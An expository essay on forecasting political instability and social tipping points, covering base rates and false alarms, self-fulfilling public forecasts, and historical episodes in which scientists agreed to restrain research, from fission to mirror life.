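The best-known model of when political instability begins comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues counted 141 episodes of civil war, sudden loss of democracy or central authority, or mass killing by a government between 1955 and 2003. Such episodes began in 1.9% of country-years.

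Because onsets are rare, they compared each of 117 onsets with three stable countries from the same region and year, using data from two years before. Their final model used only four predictors: the type of government, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and state discrimination against a minority. The type of government mattered most. Other things being equal, the odds of instability were about 37 times as high in partial democracies with bitterly opposed factions as in full autocracies.

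The model gives each country a score, and scores above a chosen cut-off count as alarms. Goldstone and colleagues chose the cut-off that made the error rates for onsets and stable cases about equal. With that cut-off, the model correctly classified about 80% of onsets and 82% of stable cases, which is what they mean by "over 80% accuracy".

They then ranked the world's stable countries for each year from 1995 to 2004 as a forecaster at the time would have, using only earlier data to set the weights.

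| Position in the ranking two years before | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 18 | 233 |
| Lower | 3 | 992 |

The top fifth contained 18 of the 21 onsets, and the top tenth contained 14. This test wasn't entirely independent, because the four predictors had been chosen using data that included most of these years. But four of the onsets were added to the data only later, and three of those were in the top fifth.

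The model ranked countries well but gave little information about timing. Shortening the lead time from two years to one improved accuracy only slightly, and lengthening it to four years reduced accuracy only to 75%. Because lead time made so little difference, the model was probably detecting lasting weaknesses rather than approaching triggers.

Goldstone and colleagues also estimated how long countries went without an onset after entering the top tenth. Almost half had an onset within five years and nearly 70% within ten. A constant hazard of 12% a year would produce similar figures, 47% and 72%. These countries were therefore much like the earlier example of a susceptible population waiting for a random trigger. The average wait was about eight years, and the hazard in any month was only about 1%.

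### Why most alarms are false

Only 18 of the 251 country-years in the top fifth (7%) had an onset two years later. This is compatible with accuracy above 80% because stable country-years were nearly 60 times as common as onsets.

Monthly forecasts have a worse version of this problem. Suppose instability begins in 1% of country-months, and a model classifies 80% of both onsets and quiet months correctly. In 10,000 country-months:

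- 100 have an onset, and the model raises an alarm for 80 of them;
- 9,900 are quiet, and the model raises an alarm for 1,980 of them;
- the share of alarms followed by an onset is 80 / (80 + 1,980), or about 4%.

An alarm raises the probability of an onset from 1% to about 4%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.25%. To catch 80% of onsets and be right in half its alarms, the model would have to correctly classify 99.2% of months without an onset.

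Overall accuracy does not show this, since a forecaster who never raised an alarm would be right in 99% of months. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) reports that a prominent earlier approach detected well under half of conflicts and that most of its overall performance came from the rarity of conflict.

The same 80% model would seem far better at predicting a more common event. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports that 40% of countries had at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025, as did 8.9% of the small map squares covering Africa and part of the Middle East.

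| What the model predicts | Base rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| An onset in a country-month (the example above) | 1% | 4% |
| An onset in a country-year, 1995–2004 | 1.7% | 6% |
| Any conflict death in a map square within a year | 8.9% | 28% |
| An onset in a sample with three stable cases per onset | 25% | 57% |
| Any conflict death in a country within a year | 40% | 73% |

The 25% row matches the samples Goldstone and colleagues used to build their model, in which 87% of the cases in the top tenth had an onset. In the 1995–2004 test, which covered all eligible countries, only about 11% of the top tenth did.

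False alarms matter less when the response is cheap. If 4% of alarms are correct, responding to every alarm is worthwhile as long as each response costs less than 4% of the harm it would prevent when the alarm is correct. An alarm with that accuracy might justify checking food stocks but would be unlikely to justify evacuating a city.

### The Arab uprisings and the years after the test

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the Goldstone model on other periods. The model's predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the years Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and it did relatively poorly in more recent years.

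The Arab uprisings of 2010 and 2011 explain part of this. They broke out in autocracies, and the model treated full autocracies as one of the two safest types of government. The other three predictors could still raise a country's score, but the most powerful predictor lowered the estimated risk for any of these countries that counted as a full autocracy.

The model was not built to predict some of these upheavals. Goldstone and colleagues left out transitions to democracy with fewer than 1,000 deaths, which excluded several of the eastern European transitions from communism and would probably have excluded Tunisia's revolution.

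However, Bowlsby and colleagues found that the decline was not simply due to the Arab uprisings. They found similar problems in models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. The original test had only 21 onsets, so luck may also have improved its result. A model that catches 70% of onsets on average would catch at least 18 out of 21 about one time in twelve.

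The choice of predictors also limits a model like this. None of the four predictors tracks whether people have begun to join a movement or how they respond when others do. *Predictive Analysis for Social Processes I* (Colbaugh and Glass, 2009) argues that standard methods often fail because they leave out this information, as they would have for Granovetter's two nearly identical crowds.

### Forecasts updated every month

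The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University, publishes new forecasts every month for up to three years ahead. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), the British, German and Canadian governments use these forecasts, though PRIO rarely learns how.

PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. This shows that it can rank countries by the severity of conflict, but most of those conflicts may already have been under way. Wars often last for years, so repeating the previous year's list might do about as well, and PRIO doesn't give that comparison. The forecasts can also change quickly. In late 2025, VIEWS's projected death toll for Sudan in 2026 more than doubled within a month as the situation there worsened.

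Researchers often compare forecasting models with simple rules. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes one such rule, called "conflictology", which uses a place's monthly death counts from the past year as the range of likely counts for the coming months. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents a more elaborate model that also uses only data on past violence, namely where and when it occurred. On the paper's main measure, the model beat the 2020 version of VIEWS for all three types of violence tested, although VIEWS also used political and economic data. VIEWS has since moved to newer models, so this result may not apply to its current forecasts.

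A record of past violence is much less helpful for forecasting in a place that has been peaceful. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Bazzi, Blair and colleagues (2022) used two decades of detailed records and hundreds of risk factors to try to predict local violence in Colombia and Indonesia a year ahead. Their models reliably identified places where violence persisted, but were poor at predicting new outbreaks and escalations. This is discouraging because new outbreaks are the cases most like tipping, and few countries have such good data.

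Recent violence also seems to lose its predictive value sooner than slow-moving conditions do. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tests forecasts based on recent patterns of deaths over six months and suggests that such forecasts are probably unreliable at twelve months. Goldstone and colleagues' predictors, by contrast, still worked after four years.

### Social scientists against simple baselines

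In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) tested whether experts who study attitudes are better at forecasting changes in them. It gave teams of researchers the recent history of twelve measures of American society and asked them to predict each measure month by month. The measures covered life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, support for the two main parties, political polarisation, and several kinds of racial and gender bias.

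The comparison was with three simple baselines: the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend.

| | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts began | May 2020 | November 2020 |
| Teams | 86 | 120 |
| Months of past data | 39 | 45 |
| Months to predict | 12 | 6 |
| Measures on which social scientists beat all three baselines | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

In the first tournament, the social scientists were no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public, although they did better on four of the twelve measures. Even in the second, the social scientists' errors on political polarisation were about twice those of the straight-line trend.

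In the first tournament, forecasts for later months were more accurate on average than those for earlier months, although forecasts usually get worse further ahead. The Forecasting Collaborative divided each error by the typical month-to-month change in past data, so a score of 1 means that a forecast was off by about one ordinary month's change. The average score was 3.2 for the first six months and 2.6 for the last six. Many teams had kept their forecasts close to the latest available figures, from early 2020. The pandemic then pushed many of the measures away from their usual levels, and the teams missed this abrupt change. Their later forecasts improved partly because the measures began to return to those levels. If society had tipped into a new state, the forecasts would presumably have stayed wrong.

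New information made forecasts more accurate. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the average score for the six months from November 2020 improved from 2.5 with their May forecasts to 2.0 with their autumn ones. Teams also tended to do better if they used past data, kept their models simple, had published on the subject or had entered forecasting competitions before. But differences in the teams and their methods explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy, and a team's confidence did not predict its accuracy. This matters outside tournaments because PsyPost's *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023) reports that psychologists who made predictions in the media early in the pandemic were often speaking outside their field.

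### Questions with a deadline

In other forecasting tournaments, participants predict whether a particular event will happen by a particular date. The Forecasting Collaborative cites research in which political experts often did no better than chance on questions about specific events. Superforecasters, the most accurate participants in a series of tournaments funded by American intelligence agencies, do much better. According to slides by Parus Analytics, a consultancy, they kept their lead over several years, did better still in teams, and were about as accurate as the Political Instability Task Force's models.

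That comparison is loose, because the models covered every eligible country, whereas tournament forecasters answered questions that somebody had thought to ask. Few people would have asked in November 2010 whether Tunisia's president would fall within three months. By early January 2011, protests were spreading and the question was obvious, but a forecast made then would have come after the unrest had begun. Good scores on topical questions therefore don't show that forecasters would have noticed the danger earlier.

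A forecaster can combine the two approaches by adjusting a model's hazard for events with known dates. Suppose a country has the 12% annual hazard typical of the top tenth, and the forecaster thinks a disputed election will triple the monthly hazard for two months. The chance of an onset that year rises to about 16%, and about two-fifths of that risk falls in those two months. The forecaster then knows better when to watch, although the most likely outcome is still no onset.

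## What happens when a forecast of tipping is published

If a government reads that a country is at high risk of civil war and prevents one, the forecast will count as a false alarm. Publishing a forecast can also make it come true. In the threshold models described earlier, people respond to how many others have already joined. But workers deciding whether to strike tomorrow can't see that number yet, so they go by how many others they expect to join. If they base that expectation on a forecast, the forecast affects the turnout.

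### The condition for a correct public forecast

According to Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them wrong. Two papers answered this objection in 1954. Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* dealt with election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with economic forecasts.

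Let p be the published forecast of the share of people who will take part, and F(p) the share who do take part after reading it. The forecast is correct only if

p = F(p)

This is Granovetter's curve with expected participation in place of past participation, so the correct forecasts lie where the curve meets the diagonal. If F is continuous, with no jumps, at least one correct forecast exists. Participation can't be below 0% or above 100%, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, and an unbroken curve must meet the diagonal somewhere. Both 1954 papers use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to several quantities at once.

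Suppose a candidate would win by 2 percentage points if nobody published a forecast, and each point of published lead adds half a point to the real one, because some voters like to back a winner. A published lead of L is correct if

L = 2 + 0.5 × L

which gives L = 4. A pollster who publishes the private estimate of 2 points will see a win by 3, while one who publishes 4 will be right. If voters prefer to help the underdog, so that each published point takes half a point away, the correct forecast is 1.3 points.

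Some voters move towards the candidate leading in the polls (the bandwagon effect), and others towards the one trailing (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues link the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concerns about fairness in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*. The UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which early rankings gave front-runners lasting advantages in local and national elections, whatever their politics. Polls can also shift opinion towards the more popular side of a policy question, according to *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies*. To account for these reactions, a pollster would have to know their net effect in that particular election.

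According to *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023), the most accurate forecast is generally biased when the pollster is unsure how strongly voters will react. Suppose the half-point bandwagon effect is an average, with a standard deviation of another half point. Publishing a lead of 4 is right on average, but the typical error is 2 points because uncertainty about the reaction grows with the published lead. Publishing a lead of 2 reduces the typical error to 1.4 points, even though that forecast is a point too low on average.

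Even when a correct forecast exists, finding it may be impossible in practice. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation in the model, including the one that describes how far people will believe the forecast.

### Two forecasts that both come true

There can also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose that 10% of a population will join a movement regardless, 60% will join if they expect at least 40% to take part, and another 10% will join if they expect at least 60%. The remaining 20% will never join. If everyone believes the published forecast, the results are:

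| Published forecast | Share who take part |
|---|---|
| Below 40% | 10% |
| From 40% to just under 60% | 70% |
| 60% or more | 80% |

Only forecasts of 10% and 80% participation come true. A forecast of 50% produces 70% participation, and if the forecaster then publishes a corrected forecast of 70%, participation rises to 80%.

A perfect score therefore can't show which forecast was right in advance. If nobody had published a forecast and people had expected the movement to fail, as earlier movements had, 10% would have joined. A forecaster who privately knew this could still have published a forecast of 80% and been right. Someone checking the record later would see only an accurate forecast of a surprising change.

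Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, explains the problem using likelihood ratios. In the example, an economist with a worthless theory publishes a prediction that a sound bank will collapse. Customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank collapses. Once the prediction was public, the bank was going to collapse whether the theory was true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the collapse is no evidence for the theory.

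Publishing a forecast often changes only the probability of the event, which makes the effect on the evidence harder to work out. In one of Kopec's examples, three voters choose between candidates X and Y by tossing coins. An analyst believes that the first voter will choose X and predicts that X will win. If the analyst doesn't announce the prediction, X has a 75% chance of winning if the belief is true and a 25% chance if it is false, so a win for X has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the analyst announces it and this persuades the second voter to choose X, the chances become 100% and 50%, and the ratio falls to 2. Other reactions to the announcement can raise the ratio to 4 or lower it to 0.75, and at 0.75 a correct prediction is evidence against the belief that produced it.

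### False popularity that became real

In a MusicLab experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts tested whether a false claim about popularity could be self-fulfilling (*Leading the Herd Astray*, 2008). They first let visitors build up real download counts for the 48 songs. In some worlds they then inverted the ranking, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular, the second most popular the second least, and so on. Every download after that was genuine and counted as usual.

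Most songs kept roughly the false rank they were given, so their invented popularity became real. But the best songs recovered in the long run, and the market as a whole did not stay inverted. People also downloaded fewer songs in total in the inverted worlds than in those with true rankings, presumably because the false rankings steered them towards songs they liked less.

A forecaster who falsely announced a winner might be right about which option finished ahead but wrong about how many people would take part. For a coalition, a false impression of momentum may bring in members who then find little reason to stay.

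*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a field experiment on early false popularity. The researchers took about 101,000 new comments on a news-sharing website and gave a random subset one fake vote each. A fake positive vote made readers 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final rating by 25% on average. A fake negative vote had no such lasting effect, because other readers corrected it.

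These experiments are closer to publishing a false poll than a false forecast. Participants thought they were seeing what others had already done, and had no reason to doubt the website. People know that a forecast might be wrong, especially when it comes from someone who wants the change. Voting for a comment also carries no risk, whereas someone who joins an illegal strike because of a false forecast may lose their job.

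### When no correct forecast exists

The 1954 argument depends on F being continuous, and thresholds can break this assumption. In the worked example, 60% of people have the same threshold, so the curve jumps from 10% to 70% when the forecast reaches 40%. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply, but correct forecasts still exist. If a higher forecast never puts anyone off, the curve can only jump upwards, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere to end on or below it.

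The main problem is downward jumps, where a slightly higher forecast leads to a much lower outcome. Suppose 70% of a company's workers will strike if it doesn't raise pay, and 30% will strike if it does. The company will raise pay if it reads a forecast that 50% or more will strike. If the forecast is below 50%, 70% will strike, and if it is 50% or more, 30% will. No published forecast can be correct, even though the forecaster knows exactly how everyone will behave.

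The astronomer John Barrow objected more broadly in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete choices at all. He was replying to Steven Durlauf, who had reviewed his book and thought the point irrelevant. Discreteness alone matters little in an election with millions of voters, because rounding to whole votes barely changes the forecast. It matters when a small change in the forecast makes many people switch together. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that the burden of Simon's proof isn't really mathematical. That seems fair, since no theorem can settle whether people respond smoothly to a forecast.

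Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to an economy with uncertainty, and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

A forecaster can get round the downward jump by choosing the forecast at random. In the strike example, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between 49% and 50%. Turnout would then be 70% half the time and 30% the other half, averaging 50%, which is very close to the average forecast. But the forecast wouldn't help anyone plan for the strike, because it would always be about 50% while turnout would be either 30% or 70%. Perdomo proves that randomised forecasts can be calibrated however people react, and gives an efficient method for finding them. The method learns from repeated cases, so a forecaster dealing with a single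 alliance couldn't use it, and the bound on its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases.

Perdomo also shows how scoring can reward a forecaster for influencing events. In his example, an event becomes one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher. Forecasts chosen at random between 50% and just above it are almost perfectly calibrated, but their Brier score is 0.25. A forecaster who publishes 0% makes the event only 1% likely and gets a better score of 0.01. A forecaster paid by Brier score would therefore earn the most by pushing the event towards certainty or impossibility, regardless of which outcome was better for everyone else.

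### Disbelief

Suppose only half of the population in the worked example believe the forecast of 80%, and the rest expect the usual 10%. On the first day, the 10% who join regardless and half of the 70% who need encouragement take part. That makes 45%, so the forecast looks badly wrong. But 45% is above the 40% threshold, so if everyone can see the turnout, participation rises to 70% on the second day and 80% on the third.

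If only 40% of people had believed the forecast, 38% would have taken part on the first day. That is just short of the threshold, and participation would have fallen back to 10% once people saw it. The forecast comes true only if the share of believers is at least

(40 − 10) / 70 ≈ 43%

The forecaster's credibility therefore also has a tipping point, and small errors in estimating it matter as much as small errors in estimating thresholds. The correct forecast also depends on the date. If half the population believed the forecast, a prediction of 40% would have been exactly right on the first day but far too low by the third.

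Palacio-Vera finds that disbelief in a forecast does less harm when enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do. He calls these people "hermits" and those who follow the expected majority "trackers". Drivers choosing the emptier of two roads are hermits, while depositors in a bank run are trackers. In his model, people revise their expectations after each error. If they revise them only partly, a group with enough hermits settles at a level of participation that doesn't depend on the forecast. A forecaster who has identified that level will eventually be right, even if few people believed the forecast at first. If everyone is a hermit and expects the latest result to repeat, participation swings back and forth forever.

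Among trackers, a forecaster's success depends on being believed. In his model, almost any forecast comes true if all the trackers believe it, whereas in the worked example only forecasts of 10% and 80% do.

Some supporters of a change may stay at home because victory looks certain, or join only because the movement seems about to fail. A forecast of success would then leave the movement with fewer members.

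### Opponents who mobilise

A forecast that change is near also warns the people who want to stop it. Suppose that, in the worked example, any forecast of 60% or more leads opponents to threaten participants, so that only the committed 10% take part. The forecast of 80% now results in 10% participation, and 10% is the only forecast that comes true.

A forecast of 50% still produces 70%, because it is high enough to encourage supporters but too low to alarm opponents. An advocate who understood this would publish 50% even though they knew it was too low. If opponents understood it too, they would stop trusting low forecasts, and the curve would change again. Public forecasts from people with a stake in the outcome are therefore hard to interpret, even when their earlier forecasts were accurate.

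Opponents can also misjudge how to respond. If they announce emergency measures against a movement that most people expected to fail, they may persuade its supporters that it has a chance. In the worked example, raising expected participation from 10% to 40% is enough.

### Sealed and conditional forecasts

A forecaster who wants to test a theory can keep the forecast private, for example by giving a sealed copy to a third party before the event. Nobody outside can react to it, so a correct forecast counts as evidence in the ordinary way. The ranking of alliances by resilience suggested earlier would be a better test if researchers sealed it, since a published list of fragile alliances might frighten members away or prompt organisers to strengthen the alliances. However, nobody can use a sealed forecast in time.

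If there were many similar cases, researchers could publish the forecasts for a randomly chosen half and keep the rest sealed. The difference in outcomes between the two halves would measure the effect of publication, and the sealed half would show how accurate the forecasts were when unpublished. This might work for towns or workplaces, but is unlikely to work for national revolutions.

A forecaster can avoid some of the difficulty by publishing a conditional forecast. In the strike example, the forecaster could publish that 70% will strike if the company doesn't raise pay and 30% will if it does. Both claims stay correct whatever the company decides, although only one gets tested. In the worked example, publishing the whole table would be more honest than announcing 80%, but it wouldn't tell people which outcome to expect, and they may look elsewhere for a clue.

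Information about preferences can affect people's choices even without a forecast, as the opinion poll did in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment. A forecaster who surveys a group and publishes only the raw answers may therefore still help tip the group.

In September 2022, news reports that three American banks might leave their climate alliance served as similar public warnings. They could have shown other banks that leaving was an option, or given the organisers time to make staying more attractive. Nobody can tell whether the reports hastened or delayed the eventual exits, because there is no comparable alliance that received no such coverage.

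## Whether scientists' agreements to restrain research were foreseeable

When scientists ask their rivals to hold back, each laboratory has to guess what the others will do, much as workers do before a strike. Scientists have made such requests about nuclear fission (1939–40), recombinant DNA (1973–75), transmissible bird flu (2012), heritable genome editing (2015–19) and mirror life (since 2024). For each case, a forecaster would want to know what was visible a year earlier, what people predicted, how long agreement took and what set it off.

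An attempt at restraint counts as a success here if the people able to do the work refrained from what the organisers specified for as long as the organisers asked. Fission counts as two attempts because largely the same people failed in 1939 and succeeded in 1940.

### Fission, 1939 and 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear chain reactions years before anyone discovered fission. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and suspected him of wanting to profit from his patents. Szilard predicted that many people would think action premature until it was too late. This was close to a real forecast made in advance,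 and it was largely right.

Szilard learned of fission in New York in January 1939. When he urged secrecy, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. According to their surviving correspondence, he told Joliot that physicists in America were discussing whether to withhold results but had not reached a conclusion. He promised to cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission, without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published evidence that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs.

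German troops had just marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy but agreed to follow most of his colleagues, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to delay its papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Laboratories would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

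Joliot refused. On 5 April his group cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported related work in Washington. Two days later the French group sent *Nature* an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. After *Nature* published it, physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments to the possibilities.

On 19 April Joliot told Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. In Granovetter's terms, his threshold was 100%, while Fermi's was a simple majority. Anyone who had known this in March could have predicted that the agreement would fail. But Joliot stated his condition only after refusing, and Weart reports that the French later remembered other reasons. They had feared losing priority and the money that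 came with it, and had doubted that everyone would honour a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting.

Once war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American physicists mostly continued. Szilard withheld a paper of his own and persuaded a few others to do the same, but a government committee told the physicists in April 1940 to organise any censorship themselves. In June the *Physical Review* printed a Berkeley paper describing the first step towards making plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. France was collapsing at the time. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had begun asking journal editors to send fission papers to his committee before printing them, and within a few weeks the committee controlled what appeared. (During the war, Time reported "voluntary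 censorship" of all American scientific publications.)

Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure only six months earlier. A forecaster who surveyed the leading physicists at the end of 1939 would therefore have recorded at least one sincere answer that no longer held by the summer of 1940. A conditional forecast would have done better. In July 1939 Szilard already hoped that physicists might later halt some publications as a "second line of defense" if the need arose.

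### Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1975

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called Paul Berg at Stanford to object to a planned experiment. Berg's group wanted to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the result into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted others and postponed the step involving the gut bacterium, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). A conference on tumour viruses in January 1973 found no evidence that the known viruses caused human cancer, and one participant remembered feeling less concerned afterwards. After that, a forecaster could reasonably have expected the worry to fade.

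By June 1973, biologists had an enzyme that cut DNA so that the pieces stuck to other DNA cut in the same way. Herbert Boyer described what it could do at that month's Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, and the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), the conference's chairs, warned that some hybrid molecules might be hazardous and suggested a study committee that could recommend guidelines, but they did not ask for a halt. About a year before the moratorium, then, outsiders could see that scientists were concerned, but would most naturally have predicted that a committee would write a report.

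The committee, led by Berg, first planned only a conference for February 1975, then worried that someone would do the riskiest experiments before the conference. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was shocked that other laboratories were already asking for the new plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA). In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories acknowledged that they had few data and were judging potential rather than demonstrated risks.

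According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it. Full compliance is hard to verify, since a laboratory that quietly ran a forbidden experiment would have left little trace.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on how to resume recombinant DNA research after a moratorium. The organisers' summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), praises the technique's remarkable potential for basic biochemistry, so they had never meant the moratorium to be permanent. Fredrickson describes the five years of angry dispute that followed in town meetings, legislatures and courts. Someone who had predicted the moratorium exactly might still not have foreseen what came after it.

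### Bird flu, 2012

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets. On 20 December the American government, on the advice of its biosecurity board, asked *Nature* and *Science* to publish the main conclusions without details that could help others repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

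A month later, in *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (2012), Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause. The Independent reported that the 39 signatories maintained that their laboratories were safe but accepted that the public was worried and that governments needed time. According to Nature's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), they agreed to stop research that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, as well as experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets.

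A year before the pause in bird flu research, a forecaster would have had little to go on except the base rate. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, calls suspensions of biomedical research almost unheard of and counts only one earlier American case, the recombinant DNA moratorium. One new suspension in the 37 years after 1974 is a rate of about 3% a year for all of American biomedicine, and much less for any one field. The odds were clearly higher after the government's request in December 2011, but a forecast made then would have come after onset.

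The researchers expected the pause to last 60 days, but it lasted about a year. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka were still arguing for its end in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*. Governments disagreed about safety at the time, with Canada requiring the highest level of containment and a Dutch advisory body accepting a lower one. The researchers ended the pause in January 2013 with that difference unresolved. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, they argued that the benefits outweighed the risks because a transmissible H5N1 virus might also emerge in nature.

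### Genome editing and mirror life

CRISPR, a cheap way of editing DNA, made it plausible to change genes that children would inherit. In March 2015 one group of scientists called for a halt to research on editing human embryos, eggs and sperm. A week later another group, which included Berg and Baltimore, discouraged only attempts to produce a genetically edited child. In April researchers in Guangzhou reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. In December an international summit in Washington called clinical use of such editing irresponsible until it was safe and had broad public support.

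The restraint failed in November 2018, when He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A year earlier, there was little about him in the public record. Several American scientists learned of his plans before the announcement, so some insiders could have forecast the failure much better than outsiders. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called for a global moratorium on clinical use of such editing, after which each country would decide for itself what to allow. No common international moratorium followed in the next few years.

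Whether He Jiankui's editing of human embryos counts as a failure of restraint depends on how failure is defined. If an agreement needs everyone to comply, as Joliot had insisted, one breach breaks it. But scientists condemned He Jiankui almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sent him to prison, so the norm may have become stronger.

Mirror life would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody try to create them without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Some of the scientists had worked towards creating mirror cells. The group expected the technology to be at least ten years away.

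As of late 2026, only two of those years have passed. Restraint so far shows little about whether the agreement will hold, because hardly anyone has had the chance to break it.

### From first call to common practice

How long agreement took depends mostly on which event counts as the first call for restraint. American secrecy on fission came about five years after Szilard's proposal of 1935, about 17 months after his letter to Joliot, and a few weeks after Breit's letters to editors. Agreement on recombinant DNA came three years after Pollack's telephone call, ten months after the publication of Singer and Soll's letter in September 1973, and almost immediately after the appeal of July 1974. The pause in flu research began on the day it was announced.

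These figures would not help much in predicting the next case. In 1971, Pollack's call was one of many private arguments between scientists. It looked like the first step toward a moratorium only after the moratorium happened.

The short final intervals also suggest that most of these agreements weren't cascades. The 39 flu researchers arranged to act together, as 15 people in Granovetter's crowd could have done, rather than joining one by one after seeing others sign. To forecast such an agreement, a person would need to know who was negotiating, and outsiders usually don't.

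### Which signs separate the successes from the failures

| Attempt | Size of community | Funders and journals | Cost of waiting | Visibility of a breach | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, spring 1939 | Two groups doing the key measurement | No common funder; some editors willing | Loss of priority and research money | High, since a breach meant publishing | Invasion of Czechoslovakia | Failed |
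| Fission, summer 1940 | A few American laboratories | Editors sent papers to Breit's committee | Lower, with original dates to be kept | High | Berkeley paper, fall of France | Held |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | About 150 people at Asilomar | One major funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Seven months until the conference, for two types of experiment | Low until publication | Easier methods, requests for plasmids | Held |
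| Bird flu, 2012 | 39 signatories | Government and both journals already involved | 60 days planned, about a year in practice | Low until publication | Government request to withhold details | Held |
| Genome editing, 2015–18 | Many laboratories and clinics | No common funder | Low for most, but fame for whoever went first | Low until announcement | CRISPR, embryo experiments | Broken |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | 38 signatories, few capable laboratories | Several funders | Low while the technology is distant | Unknown | Scientists' own risk assessment | Untested |

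The size of the research community doesn't distinguish the agreements that succeeded from the two that failed. The smallest community, in the spring of 1939, was one of the failures. Weart notes that only the Columbia group was carrying out an experiment like the French one, but the French believed that scientists everywhere were working on the problem. A forecaster who counted laboratories would have been too optimistic about an agreement, because Joliot thought he had more competitors than he did.

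Neither the visibility of a breach nor the presence of a dramatic trigger distinguishes the agreements that held from those that failed. Everyone would have noticed if Joliot broke the agreement, because it prohibited publication. The invasion of Czechoslovakia swayed Fermi but not the French physicists.

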